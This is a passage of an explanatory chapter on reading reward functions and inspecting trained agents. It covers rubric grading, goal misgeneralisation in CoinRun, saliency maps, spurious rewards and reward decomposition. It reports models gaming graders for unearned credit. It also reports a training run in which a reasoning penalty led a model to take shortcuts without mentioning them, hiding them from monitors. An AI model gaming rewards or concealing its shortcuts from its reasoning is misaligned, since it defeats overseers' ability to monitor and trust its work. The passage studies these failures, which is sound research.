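By the end of training with the weaker grader, the model was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. In 36% of its errors, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, like the fourth one in the bicarbonate rubric. In 35% it credited something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

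A better grader doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, a panel of three models given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original's answers on 78%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

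Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is what rubrics tend to reward. In their rubrics, 90% of the weight was for containing something, and less than 9% was for making true claims or leaving out unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The trained models wrote longer answers with more false claims, but this evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet rebalanced the weights to see whether the problem goes away. The panel also consisted of language models, although it agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

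This resembles the Hungry Thirsty problem in some ways. Each line of the rubric is sensible, but the behaviour that maximises the total score is not what anyone wanted. A reader can check a rubric by imagining a very long answer that mentions everything on the list but is half false, and working out what score it would get.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary code to grade rubric criteria with a definite target, such as a particular option letter or time, and a language model to grade the rest. Rubrics can also help where code can already check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a right-or-wrong reward does not penalise.

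### Explanations that ask for better demonstrations

People can also teach a reward by demonstration, and an explanation can then show the teacher what the robot has failed to learn. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Its reward is a weighted sum of four features: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. The robot has to infer the weights from a few demonstrations.

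Suppose the demonstrations all keep the cup upright but pass the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the teacher doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps keeping track of everything at once was too hard. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstration τ as

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the total of feature *i* along the path, $\theta_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the teacher paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is 0, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the data equally well, so the demonstrations can't settle the matter.

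The method compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the demonstrator does or doesn't attend to it. It then states in a plain sentence that the robot is uncertain how to handle the neglected features, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

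Twelve people then tried it with a real robot arm. In one condition the robot only asked for more demonstrations, in another it first showed the path it would currently take, and in the third it named the feature. The experimenters made sure that it named the right one. The new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward by −0.018, −0.016 and +0.021 respectively, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths. Naming the feature was statistically significantly better than the other two conditions, though the differences were small.

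The gain depends on how the robot uses the demonstrations. In the third condition, the learning algorithm could assume that people had attended to the named feature, so it gave the new demonstrations more weight on that feature and less on the others. Without this weighting, the third condition's result was −0.017, no better than the rest. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant.

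The explanations did change participants' behaviour. Those who heard the feature named mostly said they had concentrated on it, while those who watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem. However, explanations didn't measurably reduce the workload. Five of the twelve participants liked explanations best, five preferred to see the path, and two wanted no guidance. One participant who preferred the path said it made flaws easier to spot and correct.

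## Finding out what training produced

Reading a reward function correctly shows which behaviour would score best, but the trained agent may still do something else. Training can stop short of the best behaviour, and how far short depends on settings unrelated to the task. Several goals may also fit the training situations equally well, so an agent with a perfect training score can have learned a goal that nobody intended. Looking inside the agent rarely shows which of these happened, because the policy is a neural network whose parameters have no stated meaning (the black-box problem).

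### One reward function, several training settings

Booth and colleagues measured how much the training settings matter in Hungry Thirsty. They built reward functions from nine values between −1 and 1, dropped those that plainly favour standing at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, an algorithm that adjusts its estimates of the Q-values after every step. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves an estimate. They counted the steps each agent spent without hunger across all 2,000 training episodes of 200 steps, and averaged this score over ten agents.

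The ranking of reward functions at γ = 0.99 bore little resemblance to their ranking at γ = 0.8, which suggests that how well a reward function works depends on γ. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b, the measure behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient) was 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two settings agreed on the better of two reward functions about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

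| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Changing γ can change the best behaviour as well as the training, so the first three rows mix two effects. The learning rate doesn't appear in the return, so changing it affects only the training, yet it reordered the ranking about as much. Some of the reordering is probably noise, since many of the 5,196 functions must perform about equally well and an average of ten runs can easily put two of them in the wrong order.

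The extreme cases persisted when Booth and colleagues retested them with 1,000 runs per setting, so noise doesn't explain them. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents' average score was between 86,653 and 101,922 at γ = 0.8, which means they avoided hunger on 22–25% of their steps. At γ = 0.99, it was between 4,965 and 20,234, or 1–5% of steps.

This reward function is sound at both settings of γ. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four numbers gives [0, 0, 0, 1.1] without changing the ranking of policies. The agent is then rewarded only for steps when it is neither hungry nor thirsty. Maximising those steps takes the usual cycle of drinking and eating whether γ is 0.8 or 0.99, so the gap must come from learning.

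Booth and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the initial Q-values are a plausible cause. If they start at zero, an agent that gets −1 on nearly every step has to lower them to about −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 for γ = 0.8 and −100 for γ = 0.99. Until then its estimates are too high, a problem that also held back some of Müller and Kudenko's agents.

The bottom two rows of the table compare four algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants in the expert study wrote. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the algorithm DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. Booth and colleagues chose this pair because the gap was large. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

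The expert study supports Knox and colleagues' warning about trial-and-error design. Of the 22 participants the researchers could assess, 15 had discarded a reward function that clearly beat their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Training can also succeed completely and still produce the wrong goal. The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

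The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned something like "move right", which earned the same reward in training as "get the coin".

This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent gets little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward function from the one it trained on. An agent that falls into the first pit shows a failure of capability instead. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward misspecification, where an agent scores highly by exploiting a bad reward function. The CoinRun agent's reward function was good, and the agent scored badly on it.

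Langosco and colleagues also gave a mathematical test for "appears to pursue". It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability averages over reward functions *R* that an agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed policies *d* that pursue no reward function. The weights η measure how plausible each candidate was beforehand. If the first probability is higher than the second and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

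Both sums can be calculated in a small gridworld where any square could be the goal. One policy kept going to the place where the goal used to be. Its trajectories had −log probabilities of 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the other, which makes the goal-seeking explanation about 8 million times as likely. Another policy had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a new position. Under the test, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7%. The sums quickly become impossible to calculate in larger worlds, so for CoinRun the evidence is the behaviour itself.

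Agents learned wrong goals in other games too. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent rewarded for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Because no training maze separated colour from shape, the reward function doesn't determine which should count, and someone who read "+1 for the yellow line" would have had no grounds for predicting the agent's choice.

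More varied training helps, but how much variety an agent needs seems to depend on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) instead used an agent that continues to learn on the new levels without seeing rewards there, and reports that the agent pursued the coin.

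An agent's value estimates can also mislead a reader. The CoinRun agents were trained with PPO, which uses an *actor* network to choose actions and a *critic* network to estimate the return from each state. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone reading these estimates would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall.

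Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would stop there or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the critic and the actor had learned different substitutes for the coin, and only the actor's determined the behaviour.

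### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

When behaviour in training can't show whether a policy depends on the coin or the wall, researchers can use saliency maps to see which parts of the image affect its output. They make these maps by changing pixels or blurring patches, much as Michaud and colleagues did for reward networks. For another kind of map, they mask a whole object and compare the Q-values with and without it.

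In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps to make 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Agents known for their skill at the game open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The saliency map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. Researchers can test this by moving the tunnel sideways and checking whether the highlight moves with it, as it should if the agent is aiming there.

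Using versions of Atari games built for the purpose, Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. By contrast, blurring a patch of the screen produces an image that no real game would show, and a network's response to it may mean very little. The highlight on the tunnel became weaker when they moved the bricks to the left and stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and was poor evidence that the agent had a general concept of tunnels. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels, since the experiment measured the highlights and not where the ball went.

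In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient on the agent's saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because it died early, but the score's salience over time was nearly the same as in a normal game. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it didn't help predict which changes would reduce the reward most.

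The third test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which had seemed to people watching the saliency maps to light up as they came close. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its salience, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the maps.

All three hypotheses failed, but this doesn't show how often such hypotheses fail in general, because Atrey and colleagues chose them for being unusual, interesting or popular, and studied only two games. Still, they seem right to recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. They suggest writing each hypothesis as a chain from a salient concept, to something the agent has learned, to a behaviour, so that it is clear what would disprove it.

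Another way to explain a policy is to generate an altered game state in which the agent would choose a different action, as Olson and others do in work cited by Atrey and colleagues. The reader gets a contrast such as "it would have gone left if the enemy had been here", though the altered state may differ from the original in several ways at once. Verma and others write the policy itself in a small programming language. A person can then read the rule for each action, but still has to work out where a long series of actions leads. A third approach keeps the reward divided into named parts and draws a bar for how much each part contributed to a choice.

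### Random rewards that raised test scores

A reward function for mathematics questions can be very easy to read: 1 if a language model's final answer is correct, and 0 if it isn't. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that for one popular model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it hardly seemed to matter what the rewards were for. The model began with 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and improved by the following amounts:

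| An answer gets a reward of 1 if | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward is the strangest case because every policy has the same expected return under it. Every policy is therefore optimal, and someone who read the reward function correctly would predict no improvement. On Llama and OLMo models, the coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards mostly had little effect or hurt performance.

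Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the Qwen model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. (One table has 35%, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

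Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain disappeared. When they added the same condition to the reward for wrong answers, the gain on MATH-500 stayed as large as before.

It is less clear how rewards assigned by coin toss can push a model in any direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes the words in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. With random rewards, these pushes should cancel out on average. However, GRPO also limits how far each word's probability can move before it samples new answers, a step called clipping. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, only pushes in the opposite direction still count.

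Suppose the fraction is 20%. A word with a probability of 5% has limits of 4% and 6%, and clipping pulls it back from both sides. A word with a probability of 90% has limits of 72% and 108%, and because it can never reach the upper limit, clipping only helps to push it up. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Some runs improved by chance and others got worse.

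Later work disputes this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) repeated the training with and without clipping and found that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, rather than supplying a useful signal. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searched the network for the layers responsible, and describes training as switching the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

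The fresh problems seem to me the strongest evidence in this dispute, and Shao and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. But contamination and clipping could both be part of the explanation, because a process that strengthens existing habits would bring out memorised answers as well as code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as still open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Changing the prompts alone can change the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics problems. When it trained on ordinary chat requests, they barely helped on MATH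 and lowered its score on another mathematics test.

On any of these accounts, a rising score doesn't show that the model learned what the reward function describes. To check whether it did, a developer can train a second copy of the model on random rewards, repeat the experiment with another family of models, and test the models on questions written after training.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

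Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer one way around the black-box problem. If a model games its reward, its reasoning may show this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally weakened this source of evidence. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

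To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have mistakenly thought that the penalty was working.

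If the 26% is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the silent ones roughly quadrupled from 11.2 to about 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell only from 88.8 to about 80. The 61% therefore overstates the decline in open shortcut-taking, because it is based on words rather than shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites this episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

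The stated rule here was "no shortcuts", but a person could read it correctly and still be wrong about the result, because what training rewarded also depended on which text the penalty covered. Checking for this requires measuring shortcuts without relying on the model's own account, for example by inspecting the finished solutions.

### Tests that separate one goal from another

New layouts are the obvious place to start, but they only help if they vary the right thing. CoinRun's training levels differed in almost every respect except the position of the coin, and thousands more of them would have shown nothing wrong. The tester needs to list the goals that fit the training data, then find a situation in which they lead to different behaviour:

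| Test level | Goal: the coin | Goal: move right | Goal: the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | gets the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin |
| Coin halfway | gets the coin | runs past it | runs past it |
| Coin halfway, permeable wall | gets the coin | runs past it and through the wall | runs past it and stops at the wall |

The first row doesn't distinguish any of the goals, and the second doesn't distinguish the last two. Langosco and colleagues needed the third row to tell those two apart.

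The delivery robot can be tested in the same way. Suppose the wet patch was always in front of the lift during training, and the robot learned to go round it. It may be avoiding water, dark flooring or the lift. The tester could leave the lift dry, put water somewhere else, and lay a dark, dry mat on a third route. The detour around the water must be short enough to give a higher return than driving through it. Otherwise a robot with the right goal would drive through the puddle, as it did at γ = 0.9, and the tester would wrongly blame the training.

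Retraining with new *seeds* answers a different question. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it affects the network's initial parameters and what the agent tries first. If *n* agents with different seeds all pass a test, the failure rate among such agents could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If several agents are trained with different random seeds and all of them show a behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of seeds that would fail to produce it is 63% for three agents, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. Someone who wants to claim that a reward function reliably produces a behaviour therefore needs many seeds, and should repeat the tests after changing the algorithm or its settings. Someone about to deploy one particular network learns more from testing that network in many situations, since a different seed would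 produce a different agent.

These tests can only rule out goals that somebody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues tested "move right" against "move to the wall" because they had noticed that both fitted the agent's behaviour, and they acknowledge that other goals might also explain it. Saliency maps and written reasoning can suggest further goals to test.

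## Splitting reward into named parts to explain choices

At the fork, the delivery robot's Q-values are 6.39 for the wet turn and 4.78 for the dry one. They show which turn the robot will take, but not what it gains or gives up by taking it. We can find out by keeping the reward for reaching the door separate from the penalty for water, so that each turn has two Q-values:

| | Door | Water | Total |
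|---|---|---|---|
| Wet turn | 7.29 | −0.90 | 6.39 |
| Dry turn | 4.78 | 0 | 4.78 |
| Difference | +2.51 | −0.90 | +1.61 |

The wet turn loses 0.90 in water penalties and gains 2.51 because the robot reaches the door sooner. The water penalty would reverse the choice if it were more than 2.79 times as large (2.51 / 0.90).

### One Q-value for each type of reward

This method is called *reward decomposition*. The designer names the types of reward, and at each step the environment reports a list of numbers, one per type, instead of a single number. The agent learns a Q-value for each type and chooses the action with the highest total:

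$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The second equation follows from the first because a return is a sum, so we can add up the rewards step by step or type by type and get the same result. Averaging over chance events doesn't change this. Each type of reward can depend on the state in a complicated way, but all of them must use the same γ and the same policy π.

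The reward types can also have weights. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a designer can then calculate the current policy's score under any other weights without retraining. This score doesn't show what the agent would do after retraining with those weights, because it might learn a different policy.

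### Which future the parts assume

Reward decomposition began as a way to make learning easier. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent sends its Q-values for the available actions to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. In some tasks a subagent needs only a small part of the state, so it has much less to learn.

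van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate reward for every pellet, fruit and ghost. The objects on the screen can be arranged in roughly $10^{77}$ ways, but the value of getting to one particular place depends on only about 1,000 states. Their agent scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method.

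However, the Q-values behind that score were calculated as if the character would move at random from the next step on. They were good enough for choosing moves, but would have badly misled anyone who read them as a forecast of the agent's future.

In general, after each step a method moves the Q-value for type *c* towards $r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$. Methods differ in which next action *a′* they assume:

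| Method | Assumed next action | What the Q-values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture, standard form | the best one for type *c* alone | a different future for each type |
| Decomposed Sarsa | the one taken in training, including random exploration | the agent's behaviour during training |
| Decomposed Q-learning | the best one for the total | the trained agent's behaviour |

The approach in the first row can fail badly. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent between two goals, either of which ends the task. Suppose one goal gives 10, the other gives 6, and γ is 0.9. If the agent waits for a step, the first type's Q-value is calculated as if the agent will then go to the first goal, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second type's Q-value is calculated as if the agent will go to the second goal, which gives 0.9 × 6 =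 5.4. The total for waiting is therefore 14.4, which is more than the 10 for going straight to the better goal. The totals are the same on the next step, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. This happens whenever γ is above 10/16, or 0.625.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, describes an agent in a small gridworld that stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into the wall beside it until the episode ended. Its Q-values for the treasure looked reasonable, but its Q-values for gold predicted a reward from every action except taking the treasure, which would have ended the episode. The gold estimate assumed that the agent would later go to the gold, while the treasure estimate assumed that it would take the treasure.

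Decomposed Sarsa avoids this contradiction, and Russell and Zimdars showed that it leads to a globally optimal policy. But developers usually switch off exploration after training, and the Q-values still include its effects. An agent that walked beside a cliff in training and moved at random 10% of the time would have a large negative Q-value for falling, even if the trained agent never falls.

Decomposed Q-learning updates every part using the action with the highest total value, so the values of all the parts are based on the same future actions. Laroche and colleagues showed that these updates add up to ordinary Q-learning when every part sees the whole state. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part also converges to its own correct value if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a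 simple network came very close to the correct values in the gridworld.

### Comparing two actions

Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, turned the separate Q-values into explanations in 2018. A *reward difference explanation* subtracts one action's Q-values from another's, type by type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The comparison between two actions is usually drawn as a bar chart. A positive bar shows a reason for choosing the first action, and a negative bar shows a reason against it.

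For example, suppose a self-driving car chooses action A over action B:

| | Safety | Progress | Fuel | Smoothness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −2 | 14 | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Action B | −10 | 10 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Difference | +8 | +4 | −3 | −2 | +7 |

Four bars are easy to read, but twenty would not be. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only as many positive reasons as it takes to outweigh everything on the other side. First add up the disadvantages:

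$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c| = 3 + 2 = 5$$

The method then adds the positive reasons, from largest to smallest, until their sum is greater than *d*. Safety contributes 8, which is greater than *d* on its own, so the explanation leaves out progress.

Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second half, which shows why all the chosen reasons are necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than *v*, where *v* is the sum of the positive reasons in the explanation except the smallest. Here there is only one positive reason, so *v* is 0 and any disadvantage will do. The rule selects the larger one, which is fuel. The full explanation is that A is much safer, which outweighs its drawbacks, and the main drawback is fuel.

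If one action is better on every type, there are no disadvantages to outweigh and both halves are empty.

A small change in an estimate can make an explanation much longer or shorter. If the safety difference were 5.1, safety alone would still be sufficient, but at 4.9 the explanation would need progress too. Then *v* would be 4.9, and only fuel and smoothness together would exceed it. A change of 0.2 in one estimate would double the explanation from two reasons to four, and a network's estimates can easily be off by that much.

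Erwig and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that collects fruit while lightning strikes at random. The task had nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one state, a single fruit was enough to explain why moving right was better than moving left, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Explaining why right was better than up took three fruits, with a combined advantage of 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. Across all pairs of actions, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. But this was one small task, and nobody tested whether people understood the shorter explanations better.

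### Finding faults in trained agents

Juozapaitis and colleagues first wanted to help developers, so they tried the method on Lunar Lander. They separated the rewards for landing, crashing and fuel from the shaping rewards, such as those for low speed and closeness to the pad. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal sufficient explanations consisted of shaping rewards, and the landing and crash rewards hardly affected the agent's choices.

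Correctly applied potential-based shaping changes the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so its bar, which shows the difference in Q-values between two actions, should be zero. A large shaping bar means either that the shaping can change the best policy or that the estimates are wrong.

The decomposition also exposed errors that are hard to spot in a single total. When each part was trained assuming its own best future, agents had large positive Q-values for some penalties, which can only be negative. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them.

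MacGlashan and colleagues extended the method to agents that choose continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. They compared the predicted return for each type of reward with the actual return, and found that Lunar Lander agents predicted the landing reward poorly just after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so they don't show how long is left. Adding a timer to the observations improved the predictions.

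With continuous actions there is no short list of alternatives to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a reward type's *influence*, which is how much the direction of the next policy improvement would change without it:

$$I_i(s) = \big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

Here $\bar a$ is the action the agent would take, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without type *i*, and ∇ is the slope as the action changes. The two totals differ only by the weighted Q-value of type *i*, so the type's influence is how steeply that value changes with the action. A reward type that contributes 50 whatever the agent does has no influence, even though its bar is tall.

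The measure helped with a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and many robots stood still. Starting the penalty at 1% of its normal weight and raising it gradually led to significantly more forward progress. Influence can be misread, though, because the slopes of all the parts add up to zero at the best action within the allowed range. If only two parts matter, their influences must be equal at that action, even if one has a much higher Q-value.

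Predicting several Q-values is harder than predicting one. The simplest version of the method performed significantly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight environments. With two changes to the training, it slightly outperformed the ordinary algorithm overall, so the explanations need not reduce performance.

Saulières lists six groups that have combined decomposition with other kinds of explanation, including Iucci and others, who added automatically generated explanations of the whole policy. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) extends decomposition to several cooperating agents that adjust video compression.

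### Do non-experts understand an agent better?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack something in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or friendly units were damaged.

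All four groups of participants saw the game and the agent's moves. One group also saw bars for six reward types, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

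Only people who saw both bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, the two that saw bars did significantly better than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The pooled result includes the people who saw both, so it doesn't show that bars are enough by themselves. The effect was also modest. Seeing bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores, as estimated from the reported statistics.

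The descriptions show what people learned from each kind of explanation. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen the maps.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent expected large penalties for attacking allies, even after moves that attacked an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack allies unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to decomposed Sarsa. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random while exploring, and its Q-values still included those attacks. The participant with the highest score worked out that the agent therefore gave a positive value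 to its own destruction, because dying would prevent it from harming its allies later.

Reward bars therefore let some beginners find a real fault that watching the game didn't reveal. But only around one in eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars reported it.

The results for prediction were much less encouraging, as no kind of explanation helped consistently and no group improved over time. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did no better than guessing. Everyone who saw only bars got one of these situations wrong. Bars may have helped when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that was threatening a friend. Only 19 people predicted that move, and about 13 of them had seen bars.

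In three other situations, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. Reading both explanations added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. The combined group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues describe the combined explanation as "far from a panacea" in a journal version of the study.

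Describing an agent and predicting what it will do may be different skills. A participant could learn from the bars that the agent valued its allies highly and still not know which of four attacks would score best on a new map.

### Telling agents' priorities apart

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked the easier question of which of two rewards an agent prioritises. After screening, they had 127 online participants for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The driving agents differed in how much reward they got for speeding up, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane.

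Half of the conditions included reward bars. The researchers also varied whether participants saw randomly sampled moments of play or moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks situations where the choice of action makes a big difference.

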